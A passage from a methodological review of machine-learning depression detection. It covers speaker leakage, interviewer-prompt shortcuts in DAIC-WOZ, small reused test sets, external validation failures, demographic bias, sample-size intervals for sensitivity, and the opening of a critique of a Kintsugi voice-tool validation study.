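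*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, from the same group, used a different speech network and a plain logistic regression, and relaxed the rules of a strict test one at a time. Letting segments from the same speaker into both the training and test sets raised F1 from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA. AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.888 on E-DAIC and from 0.706 to 0.933 on MODMA. Standardizing the measurements using the training and test data together, another common mistake, changed F1 by less than 0.001. Calling every MODMA participant depressed gives an F1 of 0.61, close to the strict test's result, so nearly all of the apparent success on that dataset came from speaker overlap.

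Sha and colleagues found or suspected this problem in 12 of the 25 studies they reviewed. Dividing the data by recording doesn't always prevent it. Some people appear in several D-Vlog videos, so researchers have to put all of a person's videos in the same split.

Developers can test their own code for leakage by assigning each speaker a random label, using it for all of that speaker's segments, and then training and testing as usual. The labels no longer contain any information about depression, so accuracy should fall to chance if no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. If accuracy stays high, the model is recognising speakers from the training set.

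### Stable voices and changing moods

Some ordinary voice measurements are very consistent for each speaker but barely related to depression. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured the pitch, pitch range, loudness and duration of individual words and averaged each over many words per person. In DAIC-WOZ, the averages from two halves of the same interview had a consistency between 0.84 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. None of the four had a correlation above 0.044 in either direction with the PHQ-8 depression score. With 189 people, that result rules out a correlation of 0.16 or more.

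They also analyzed 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks, this time looking at symptoms of post-traumatic stress, not depression. The voice measurements were again very consistent, but their day-to-day changes were almost unrelated to the same person's symptoms that day, with correlations below 0.04.

Part of that consistency may come from the recording conditions, since the two halves of a DAIC-WOZ interview share a room and a microphone. A model that seems to recognise a voice may be detecting those conditions. The results also cover only four simple measurements in English, and a learned embedding could contain more information. The data are still compatible with a small difference, about 0.3 standard deviations, between the depressed participants and the rest. But a measurement that is steady for each person and nearly unrelated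 to symptoms helps a model only if the test lets it recognise people.

Leakage matters even for systems meant to follow patients over time, where a clinic would have earlier recordings of the same person. A model that recognizes a speaker and repeats their earlier label can score well on DAIC-WOZ, where a speaker's label never changes, but it would miss the changes that follow-up is meant to detect.

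*Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues, 2024) used suitable data for this. Its 22 hospital patients recorded 710 short videos of themselves over up to 26 days and rated their symptoms each time. During this period they stayed awake for about 36 hours as a treatment, which quickly improves many patients' mood, so their ratings varied a good deal. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 89 voice measurements and divided the data in five ways.

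They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in symptom ratings that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their mean)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is the score for always predicting the mean of the tested ratings, and a negative value is worse than that. No model had a positive R² when tested on patients who were not in its training set. Training on the earlier half of the recordings and testing on the later half also failed. This was largely another test on new patients, because recruitment took over three years and only three patients appeared in both halves. When each patient's recordings alternated between the training and test sets, the best model reached an R² of 0.339.

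Hartnagel and colleagues see this as a promising sign for personalized models, and it may be. However, 47% of the variation in the ratings was between patients, so a program that only recognised each patient and predicted their usual rating would have an R² of about 0.47, higher than the best model. The study used random guesses and the mean or median of all the ratings as baselines. A monitoring system has to predict ratings better than each patient's own average does before anyone can say that it follows patients' moods.

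Testing a model on speakers it wasn't trained on doesn't stop it from relying on traits that many speakers share. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) shows that gender bias in DAIC-WOZ can lead researchers to overstate performance. Because a larger share of the women than of the men in the dataset are depressed, a model can improve its score by detecting a speaker's sex. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for men and women reveals this, because a model that detects only sex has a Youden's J of zero within each group.

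### Reading the interviewer's questions

In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden operator controls the virtual interviewer, hears the participant's answers and chooses each prompt from a set of 191. If a participant says that a doctor once diagnosed them with depression, the operator will probably ask next how long ago that was and whether they still go to therapy. A model can then infer from the prompts what the participant said, even if it never sees the answer.

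Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training the same models on either the participants' words or the interviewer's. One model was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and estimates how strongly each word points to depression. On the 35 development interviews, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with the interviewer's. The researchers deliberately exploited the flaw by flagging only people whom both versions flagged, which gave 0.90, the highest score from text on this dataset at the time.

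Those three scores correspond to five, four and three errors among 35 people, so the ranking depends on single interviews. The striking result is that a model did this well without using anything the interviewee said.

The graph network also shows which words it relied on. These were spread over the whole conversation in the participants' speech, but in the interviewer's speech they were concentrated in one stretch after the halfway point, where the interviewer asks about past mental health problems. In one interview, the model used just four questions, all of them follow-ups. It did not use the question about whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression, presumably because people in both groups were asked it. Burdisso and colleagues also trained Longformer, a language network designed for long documents, on parts of the interviewer's text. The second half alone gave a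 macro-F1 of 0.84, the same as the full text, and the first half gave 0.60.

In a follow-up with some of the same researchers, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, extended the comparison to E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. These are the macro-F1 scores for Longformer:

| Test data | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 |
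| DAIC-WOZ, official test set | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, official test set | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The pattern is less uniform than the 2024 results suggested. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, Longformer did much worse with the interviewer's words than with the participant's. The development-set score of 0.73 is also well below the 0.84 that Burdisso and colleagues reported for the same kind of model and data, a sign that such small comparisons are unstable.

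ANDROIDS is the clearest case. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet their words still separated patients from healthy volunteers almost perfectly. The graph network also did this, scoring 0.97, and relied on prompts about family, work and how the person had spent the past week. Watawana and colleagues attribute this to recurring prompts and their place in the interview. The interviewers may also have spoken differently to people they knew to be patients, but the transcripts aren't enough to tell whether they did.

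All of this evidence comes from text, but Danylenko and Unold think a similar effect is plausible in audio because the recordings contain the same questions. They count 28 of 66 DAIC-WOZ papers that include the interviewer's turns and another 17 that don't make clear whether they do. Cutting out the interviewer stops a model from using the questions directly, but an answer such as "I stopped going to therapy" still reveals what was asked. Extra follow-up questions may also make the interview longer, so its length could carry information about the label.

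A developer can measure the problem by training a version of the system on only the interviewer's side of the conversation. If it does about as well as the full system, the full system's score is weak evidence that depression can be detected from the participant's speech. Testing on separate parts of the interview, as Burdisso and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on one group of questions.

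In Ishikawa and Duke's E-DAIC system, the language model that rates each participant also receives the interviewer's questions. They argue that it can't have learned the shortcut, because they never trained it on the dataset's labels and they pass on only one number per person. That rules out the mechanism that Burdisso and colleagues found, in which a classifier learns which prompts go with which label. But even without that training, a capable language model can infer something from a question about how long ago the participant was diagnosed. Running the same model on the participant's answers alone would show how much the questions contribute.

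### When the model relies on stated symptoms

Ishikawa and Duke also tested how much a model's score depends on the topic of conversation. A language model graded short stretches of each E-DAIC transcript from 0 (no depressive topic) to 3 (a strong and direct one). The researchers then took two sets of passages from each participant, one that discussed symptoms heavily and one that discussed them little, each with at least ten seconds of speech. They scored both sets with a text model and an audio model.

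On a scale from 0 to 1, the text model's scores were 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-dense passages, while the audio model's were 0.004 lower. The gap between the two models, measured on the 132 participants with usable passages for both, was large in each of five runs with different random seeds. An automatic grader chose the passages, and a different grading scheme would change the exact figures.

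Each participant supplied both kinds of passage, so differences between people can't explain the shift. The text comparison covers all 275 participants, most of whom are not depressed. A change of 0.42 is enough to move many people across a threshold, so whether someone is classified as depressed could depend on whether the interviewer asked about sleep.

The flat audio scores are harder to interpret. They show that the audio model's output doesn't depend on the topic, but not whether it depends on depression. The model could be responding to how people speak. It could also be giving everyone nearly the same score, which would fit the finding that adding audio did not consistently improve the E-DAIC system.

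A system can reasonably rely on what people say about their symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke point out that talk of mood, sleep, appetite or suicidal thoughts is clinically meaningful, and psychiatrists use it too. If a system is meant to summarize an interview that includes questions about symptoms, its output should depend on the answers.

It becomes a fault when the developer claims more than that. People mention far fewer symptoms in an ordinary phone call than in a clinical interview, so results from interviews overstate how well a system can detect depression from calls. The system will also miss people who play down their symptoms, whom questionnaires already miss.

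Li and colleagues' results from life-history interviews suggest that ordinary conversation contains some signal of depression. Developers should report a system's results separately for passages that say little about symptoms, to show how much of that signal it can use. Better still, they should test the system on the kind of conversation it will be used on.

### Small test sets that everyone reuses

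The official E-DAIC split has 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. Classifying one more person correctly in the test set raises accuracy by 1.8 points, and papers often claim the best result by a few points.

Ishikawa and Duke checked whether the test set can support such claims. They built 96 systems by crossing eight combinations of audio, video, text and the language model's rating with two ways of summarizing a whole interview and six standard learning methods. They ranked the systems twice, once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and once on the official test set.

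| Comparison of the two rankings | Result |
|---|---|
| Official-test rank of the best system by cross-validation | 20th |
| Cross-validation rank of the best system on the official test | 41st |
| Systems in the top three of both rankings | none |
| Typical (median) change in rank | 15.5 places |
| Pairs of systems whose order reversed | 25% |

They then drew 56 people at random from the 56 in the test set, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems again. This procedure, called the bootstrap, imitates testing a different group of similar people. Across 4,000 draws, the apparent winner came first only 32% of the time, and its plausible rank ranged from 1st to 19th.

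The test set can still be used to separate good systems from bad ones, since the two rankings have a correlation of 0.70. Many of the 96 systems were variations on each other, and similar systems swap ranks easily. Some of the disagreement may also come from the switch to a fully automated interviewer in the test set. But a lead of two or three points on these 56 people is not evidence that one method is better than another.

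Scores from a small test set become more misleading when many groups reuse it. Suppose 20 research groups each build a system with a true accuracy of 70%, and the systems make unrelated errors. On a test of 56 people, each system will usually score within about six points of 70%, but the best of the 20 will score about 81% on average. If only the best result gets attention, the field will seem to have improved by 11 points even though all 20 systems are equally accurate. The effect is smaller in practice because real systems tend to fail on the same people.

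Choosing a design on the same data used to report its result inflates the score. Watawana and colleagues kept the version of their graph network that did best on the DAIC-WOZ development set. The version using the participants' words scored 0.85 on that set and 0.59 on the official test set, while the one using the interviewer's words fell from 0.88 to 0.62. Burdisso and colleagues also reported their 0.90 on the development set, because the test labels were not public, so it probably overstates how well the shortcut works on new interviews.

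Cross-validation across the whole dataset makes better use of a small number of participants, provided that each person's recordings stay together. Ishikawa and Duke's leave-one-out result uses 275 people, while the official test set has 56. Every choice, including the features, settings and threshold, must be made without data from the person left out. Even then, a group that tries 50 designs on the same 275 people and publishes the best one has selected partly for luck. The paper should therefore report how many designs were tried, and a comparison of two systems should include a confidence interval for the difference between them on the same people.

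### Repeated runs and a baseline that knows nothing

Papers rarely supply the information needed for these checks. Danylenko and Unold reviewed 66 papers that predict PHQ-8 totals, and only five documented their methods well enough for someone else to rebuild the experiment. The most common gap was the training procedure, which 47 papers did not describe adequately.

| Practice | Papers, out of 66 |
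|---|---|
| Results on a held-out test set | 20 |
| Code available | 10 |
| Results from a single run only | 54 |
| Unclear which part of the data the results come from | 8 |
| R² reported | 4 |
| Confirmed speaker leakage | at least 6 |

When a paper leaves out details, readers can't check whether its result is right, though the omission doesn't prove it wrong. The five well-documented papers all used different participants for training and testing. Three of them still included the interviewer's prompts, and the lowest errors came from those three.

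A single run on a small dataset is unreliable because chance can change the result considerably. Sha and colleagues ran a simple classifier 50 times with different random seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. The classifier labels each recording by the most similar ones in the training data and has no random steps, so the spread presumably comes from which people landed in the test set. Only one of their 25 studies used several seeds. Researchers should therefore redraw the split between training and test data each time they repeat the training.

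Danylenko and Unold then ran an experiment of their own on predicting PHQ-8 totals. They set aside 20% of the DAIC-WOZ participants as a final test. With the rest, they ran cross-validation in two ways, dividing the data either by participant or by utterance, so that the same person could be in both training and validation data. Each version ran 25 times. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual PHQ-8 totals, in points. These are the results for audio:

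| Method | Validation error | Validation R² | Error on new people | R² on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio model, divided by participant | 4.98 | −0.25 | 5.00 | −0.06 |
| Audio model, divided by utterance (leakage) | 3.60 | 0.26 | 5.37 | −0.25 |
| Predicting the training mean for everyone | – | – | 5.15 | −0.10 |

Leakage made a failed model look successful on the validation data and perform worse on new people. This probably happened because training stops when the validation error stops improving. With leakage, the error kept falling as the model memorized voices, so training ran longer. For text alone, the validation error was only slightly lower with leakage (4.51 instead of 4.76), a difference that chance could explain.

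Danylenko and Unold conclude that the leak-free model did worse than predicting the mean. Its negative R² shows that it did worse than the mean of the tested people's own scores, which nobody would know in advance. A real program could use the mean of the training participants' scores, and the leak-free audio model did better than that on new people by 0.15 points. That difference is too small to be of practical use on a 24-point scale.

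The experiment isn't a fair test of what audio can do in general, because the model judged single utterances of 10 to 30 seconds, each labelled with the score for the whole interview, and used only about a quarter of the recorded time. But it is a useful warning about the error figures in other papers. The five well-documented studies report validation errors from 3.76 to 5.51 points, and a model that had learned almost nothing would have an error well within that range. An error in points is hard to interpret without knowing the error from always predicting the mean for the same people.

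### What to check first in a paper

Some flaws make a score uninterpretable and others only make it less precise, so it saves time to look for them in this order:

1. **How the researchers divided the data.** The paper should state that no person appears in both training and test data, and that the division came before any cutting into segments. If it doesn't, and there is no code to settle the matter, the score can't be used. An accuracy above 90% from DAIC-WOZ audio is a reason to look twice.
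2. **Which data produced the headline number.** If the researchers also used those people to choose the model, the features or the threshold, the score is too high by an unknown amount.
3. **What went into the model.** Look for the interviewer's words or voice, and for a version trained on the interviewer alone. For text systems, look for results on passages without symptoms.
4. **What a program that ignores the recording would score.** For a yes/no label, calculate this from the number of depressed people in the test set. For a PHQ-8 total it is the training mean, and for repeated recordings it is each patient's own average.
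5. **How many depressed people the test included.** With a dozen, a difference of one or two people can decide which system wins, however many segments they supplied.
6. **How much the result varies.** Look for several random splits as well as several training runs, and for an interval around any claimed improvement.

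## Testing on other people, settings and groups

Depression detection looks fairly accurate when results are averaged over many studies. In 2024, Liu and colleagues pooled eight deep-learning studies of speech and found an accuracy of 87%. Maran and colleagues, who also included older methods and conference papers, found 81% using the best result from each study and 66% using the worst. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports 80% for transcripts and other text.

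The figure for text overstates how well the systems perform. The reviewers could calculate balanced accuracy for only 16 of the text studies, and it averaged 71%, equivalent to a Youden's J of 0.42. One study in the review tested a system on the emails of 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had depression. The system's accuracy was 92.5%, lower than the 97% it would have reached by classifying every patient as not depressed, and it detected only 13% of the depressed patients.

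Much of this research also relies on data from the same few hundred volunteers. DAIC and its derivatives supplied over half of the results that Fisher and colleagues collected, and DAIC-WOZ alone appears in 35 of the 105 speech studies in Maran and colleagues' review. Fisher and colleagues counted each dataset only once in their averages, so DAIC does not dominate the 80% figure. However, they used the best-performing model from each study.

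Most studies train and test a model on different people from the same dataset. External validation, which tests a finished model on people and recordings from another source, is less common. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations that used clinicians' assessments as labels, a rule that excludes DAIC. Twelve included external validation, but only three of those tested a model that had been fixed in advance on a newly recruited group of patients. Only three of the 37 took place in an ordinary clinical or community setting. The median evaluation had 118 participants, and 23 of the 37 used Chinese speech.

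### Two near-perfect systems on unfamiliar data

Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two public systems that had scored almost perfectly on their own datasets. The Chinese system uses CMDC interview transcripts. A language network converts each question and answer into numbers, a logistic regression turns these into a probability of depression, and the average over all questions is the person's score. On CMDC participants left out of training, it had an F1 of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.98. The Italian system combines a voice model with a text model and had a macro-F1 of 0.96 on ANDROIDS.

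They then ran both on other datasets without adjusting anything, including the threshold of 0.5. One of these, PDCH, contains Chinese clinical consultations with Hamilton scores, and they tried three cutoffs on it for the Chinese system.

| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| Chinese text | PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
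| Chinese text | PDCH, Hamilton 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| Chinese text | PDCH, Hamilton 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| Chinese text | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| Chinese text | ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |
| Italian voice and text | CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.400 | 0.630 |
| Italian voice and text | MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| Italian voice and text | PDCH | 62 | 0.503 | 0.520 |
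| Italian voice and text | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.524 |

The macro-F1 scores are so low because the systems gave nearly everyone the same label. If a system gives all N people one label, and n of them actually have it, its macro-F1 is n / (N + n). E-DAIC has 86 depressed people among 275, so labelling everyone depressed gives 86/361, or 0.238, which is exactly what both systems scored. In CMDC, 52 of 78 people are not depressed, so labelling no one depressed gives 52/130, or 0.400, which is the Italian system's score. Other combinations of errors could produce one of these scores by chance, but are very unlikely to produce all of them.

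On PDCH, the Chinese system's macro-F1 rises from 0.127 to 0.446 as the Hamilton cutoff gets stricter, while its AUROC falls. These scores are consistent with a system that labelled all 62 people "not depressed". A stricter cutoff moves more people into that category, so labelling everyone "not depressed" would be correct more often and macro-F1 would rise.

A clinic could fix a wrong threshold by labelling a local sample, choosing a new threshold on it and testing that threshold on other local patients. A new threshold can't fix poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of people's scores. If scores in the depressed and non-depressed groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 allows a J of about 0.85 at the best threshold, while an AUROC of 0.67 allows only about 0.25. A better threshold could therefore have lifted the Chinese system from useless to weak on MODMA.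 Even that is uncertain, because with 36 people the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.48 to 0.86, which includes chance. On PDCH, the system ranks people so poorly that a new threshold would help little.

The change of language explains some of the failures but not these, because CMDC, MODMA and PDCH are all in Chinese. The Italian system's text model, by contrast, relies on a network trained to judge sentiment in Italian, and its AUROC on CMDC was 0.288, worse than guessing. Ishikawa and Duke rightly draw no conclusions from this about text models in general.

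The most encouraging result came from the Italian voice model, which reached an AUROC of 0.768 (interval roughly 0.65 to 0.89) when used alone on CMDC. It had learned something from Italian speakers that also separated Chinese patients from healthy volunteers. But it performed at chance on E-DAIC (0.518) and MODMA (0.482). MODMA, like CMDC, compares Chinese patients with healthy people, so neither the language nor the kind of participant explains why the model worked on CMDC but not MODMA. The two datasets used different speaking tasks, rooms and microphones, and MODMA's small sample may also have played a part.

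### The same task at another hospital

An easier test changes the hospital but keeps the same language, speaking task and method of diagnosis. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in Germany in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*. They had reported an AUROC of 0.93 in an earlier study of 44 patients and 52 healthy volunteers in Aachen. They then trained new models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on 20 patients and 19 volunteers in Oldenburg. At both hospitals, clinicians made the diagnosis by DSM-5 criteria, and participants spoke to a tablet computer about one good and one bad event in their lives. At least one author is affiliated with ki:elements, a company whose software computed the speech measurements.

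| What the model used | AUROC (95% interval) | Patients found, of 20 | Volunteers cleared, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and years of education | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.84) | 13 | 14 |
| Speech | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.75) | 19 | 6 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.74) | 13 | 10 |
| Beck inventory | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.94) | 11 | 19 |
| Beck inventory and speech | 0.83 (0.67 to 0.95) | 14 | 16 |
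| Beck inventory and adjusted speech | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.91) | 12 | 13 |

Menne and colleagues' reading of the 0.63 as modest but real transfer is generous. Age, sex and education did at least as well without any recording, and once the researchers removed the influence of age and education from the speech measurements, the interval included chance. They also tried five kinds of classifier for each set of inputs and listed the best. If they chose the best one using the Oldenburg data, the 0.63 is slightly too high.

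They see more promise in combining speech with the Beck inventory, because adding speech raised sensitivity from 55% to 70%. The combination found three more patients but also raised three more false alarms, and Youden's J barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54. Lowering the questionnaire's threshold might have produced the same trade-off without recording speech.

A model trained at one hospital can go wrong at another, as measurements of shimmer show. Shimmer is the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, which makes a voice sound rough. For the bad event, it averaged 12.7% among the Aachen volunteers and 14.7% among the patients, so a model trained there could learn that rough voices indicate depression. In Oldenburg, shimmer also averaged 14.7% among the patients but was 16.9% among the volunteers. A model that had learned the Aachen pattern would flag healthy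 people in Oldenburg, and the speech model did flag 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers there.

Menne and colleagues attribute the difference to recording conditions, because the hospitals used different tablets and nobody fixed the distance to the speaker's mouth. This probably explains part of the difference, but a worse microphone should have raised the patients' figures as well. The Oldenburg volunteers were also older, at 42 on average against 26 in Aachen, and the Oldenburg patients had lower Beck scores, averaging 16 against 26. The analysis allowed for age. Chance could also have contributed, since each Oldenburg group had only about 20 people.

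With both hospitals combined, patients paused more often and for longer in total than the volunteers, and Menne and colleagues recommend such timing measurements as the more robust ones. But patients also told much longer stories, averaging 81 seconds for the bad event against the volunteers' 31. Pauses made up 58% of the patients' average recording time and 56% of the volunteers'. Most of the difference in pausing therefore seems to come from patients talking longer, which is a less obvious sign of slowed speech. Story length could also depend on how interviewers at a new clinic word the request.

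Other attempts to transfer models have had mixed results. Menne and colleagues cite a model trained on Hungarian speech that predicted Beck scores in German and Italian with an average error of about 7 points, and another system whose performance was stable across Chinese and English. They also cite several that lost much of their accuracy when the country or the recording conditions changed.

### Faces in two kinds of conversation

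There is less evidence on video, and most of it comes from a single dataset. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of recordings. In one, 148 mothers on low incomes spent about 15 minutes trying to settle a disagreement with a child in early adolescence. The 73 mothers in the depressed group had been treated for depression in the past and had recent symptoms. In the other set, clinicians at the University of Pittsburgh interviewed 50 patients up to four times during treatment, giving 135 sessions. All the patients had a diagnosis at the start, and a session counted as depressed if the Hamilton score was 15 or more.

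The researchers built two kinds of system. The handcrafted one summarized action units and the position and speed of the head and face, and passed 293 numbers to a support vector machine. The deep one used a network that had learned from nine million images of faces. It judged each speaking turn separately and called the session depressed if at least half the turns were. No person appeared in both training and test data. These are the balanced accuracies, where 0.50 is chance:

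| System | Mothers | Patients | Trained on mothers, tested on patients | Trained on patients, tested on mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Action units only | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action units with head and face movement | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The handcrafted system beat the deep one in both settings, but the difference was statistically significant only among the patients. The significance test also treated 135 sessions from 50 people as independent, which makes a significant result too easy to get. Neither system performed well even in a familiar setting, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63, equivalent to a J of 0.27.

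The models lost almost all of their performance in the other setting. Those using action units had a J of only 0.07 to 0.09. The model based only on head and face movement, when trained on patients, classified all 148 mothers as depressed. The Chinese and Italian systems also collapsed into giving one answer. Bilalpur and colleagues don't report AUROC, so readers can't tell whether a local threshold would have helped.

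Head and face movement gave a balanced accuracy of 0.63 with patients and 0.47 with mothers. This fits the suggestion that depression may look different in a clinical interview and in an argument with a teenager. But the labels also differed. The mothers were labelled by whether they had a history of depression, and the patients by whether they were still quite ill or had improved. For some mothers, several weeks passed between the assessment and the filming. A model could therefore measure facial movement accurately and still fail when trained on one label and tested on the other. Similarly, one voice model gave different results for the same pregnant women depending on the questionnaire.

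### When a good average hides a group

A system can fail one group of people in its own dataset without anyone noticing. The ratios Maran and colleagues quote for DAIC-WOZ imply that about 38% of the women and 22% of the men reach the PHQ-8 cutoff for depression, or roughly 33 of 86 women and 23 of 103 men. A system that flagged every woman and no man would find 59% of the depressed participants and clear 60% of the others, for an overall J of 0.19, but it would miss every depressed man.

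Errors can differ between the sexes even if the voice is equally informative in both. Suppose a model ranks people with an AUROC of 0.76 within each sex, gives correct probabilities for both, and flags anyone whose probability of depression is at least 30%. With the DAIC-WOZ proportions, and bell-shaped scores, the result would be:

| Group | Depressed people found | Others cleared |
|---|---|---|
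| Women | 81% | 55% |
| Men | 54% | 82% |
| Everyone | 70% | 71% |

The model starts from a lower probability of depression for men, so it needs stronger evidence from a man's voice before it flags him. The overall figures look balanced even though the model misses nearly half of the depressed men. A lower threshold for men would even out the errors, but a man and a woman with the same estimated probability could then get different results.

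Fewer men in the dataset count as depressed, but some researchers suspect that men tend to report fewer symptoms on questionnaires than they have. If so, the PHQ-8 has missed some depressed men, and a model trained on its labels learns to miss them too.

Bailey and Plumbley found that rebalancing the DAIC-WOZ data and using raw audio could reduce the effects of the gender bias. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025). Rebalancing stops a model from using sex as a shortcut, but it can't supply a signal that is missing in one group, and there is evidence that some language signals are missing in this way.

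*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined the Facebook posts of 868 people in the United States who had filled in the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Earlier research had repeatedly linked depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". This link held among White participants, but Black participants used these words at much the same rate whether or not they were depressed. Words about worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider followed the same pattern.

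The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both on people they had held back. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores:

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the study by Rai and colleagues, a model trained entirely on Black participants did no better for them than a model trained on White participants, with similar amounts of text in both cases. Collecting more data from Black participants, the usual remedy for a poorly served group, might still help, but the features seem to be the larger obstacle. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may show in other word categories, or in tone and speech rate. Their study covers written posts, so it is not known whether the gap extends to interviews or to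 the sound of the voice. Developers of transcript-based systems should have to show that their systems don't have the same gap.

Bilalpur and colleagues compared face-based systems across groups using the equalized odds ratio. To calculate it, they divided the lower of two groups' sensitivities by the higher, did the same with the false-alarm rates, and took the smaller result. A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal error rates. Among the patients, the deep network scored 0.54 for race and 0.74 for sex, the full handcrafted system scored 0.68 and 0.80, and action units alone scored highest, at 0.87 and 0.98. Among the mothers, the deep network and the full handcrafted system scored about the same for race, at 0.73 and 0.72.

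The comparison by race among patients rests on 16 sessions from seven non-white people. If about 60% of those sessions counted as depressed, as in the whole dataset, only about six non-depressed sessions were left to calculate the false-alarm rate. Against a rate of one in three among white patients, two false alarms in six sessions would give a ratio of 1, and one would give 0.5. The whole gap between the deep network and the action units could therefore come from one session. A system that flags everybody would also score a perfect 1, so the ratio should be reported with each group's sensitivity and specificity.

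### How many depressed people each group needs

Sensitivity depends only on the depressed people in a test, so their number decides how precise it is. A simple approximation for the 95% margin of error, with n depressed people, is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n)

If the expected sensitivity is 80%, estimating it with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 62 people with depression (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1²). Halving the margin requires four times as many.

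The approximation is inaccurate for small groups and for percentages near 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is safer. The speech model in Oldenburg detected 19 of 20 patients with depression. Menne and colleagues resampled the same participants and got an interval of 84% to 100%, but resampling can't produce many missed patients when the data contain just one. The Wilson interval is 76% to 99%.

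Splitting such a sample by sex leaves too few patients to measure sensitivity precisely for either group. Eight of the 20 Oldenburg patients were women. If a model found six of them, its sensitivity for women would be 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%, so it could be missing more than half of depressed women or fewer than one in ten.

The next table gives Wilson intervals for a group in which the system finds 80% of the depressed people. The last column shows how many people a study would have to test in that group if it recruited without regard to symptoms and 10% were depressed.

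| Depressed people in the group | 95% interval for sensitivity | People to test at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 100 |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 200 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 500 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 1,000 |
| 250 | 75% to 84% | 2,500 |

A reasonable target for a usable estimate is about 100 depressed people per group. With fewer than 50, a developer can rule out only gross failures. These counts must be of different people, not repeat sessions with the same person. The Pittsburgh recordings, for example, contain 87 sessions with women but only 32 women.

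Showing that two groups differ takes a larger sample. Suppose a system finds 80 of 100 depressed women and 70 of 100 depressed men. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so sensitivity could be equal in the two groups. A study needs about 290 depressed people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. DAIC-WOZ has around 33 depressed women and 23 depressed men. A finding of "no significant difference between men and women" in a dataset of that size is very weak evidence that the system works equally well for both. Some companies have samples large enough for a more informative comparison.

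Researchers can reach these numbers sooner by recruiting more depressed people from the smaller groups, since sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence. The extra recruits should have the same range of severity as the depressed people the system will be used on. If they all come from a psychiatric ward, the study will estimate sensitivity with a narrow confidence interval, but only for ward patients.

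## Reading the validation studies of commercial voice tools

Kintsugi, Ellipsis Health and the London company thymia have each tested a voice tool on far more people than DAIC-WOZ contains, so a few lucky classifications can't explain their results. But the checks that reveal flaws in weak small studies also reveal problems in these.

### Kintsugi's 2025 study

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5. Participants used their own devices to answer "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, and filled in the PHQ-9. The researchers used data from 10,442 people for training and 4,456 for validation.

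The tool gives each voice a score from 0 to 1. It reports signs of depression for scores above 0.5631, reports none for scores below 0.4449, and recommends further evaluation for scores in between. Measured against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% confidence interval 69.0% to 73.5%) and specificity was 73.5% (71.5% to 75.5%). These figures exclude the 920 people in the middle band, 21% of the validation set. If depression was as common among them as among the others, counting them all as negative would lower sensitivity to about 57%.

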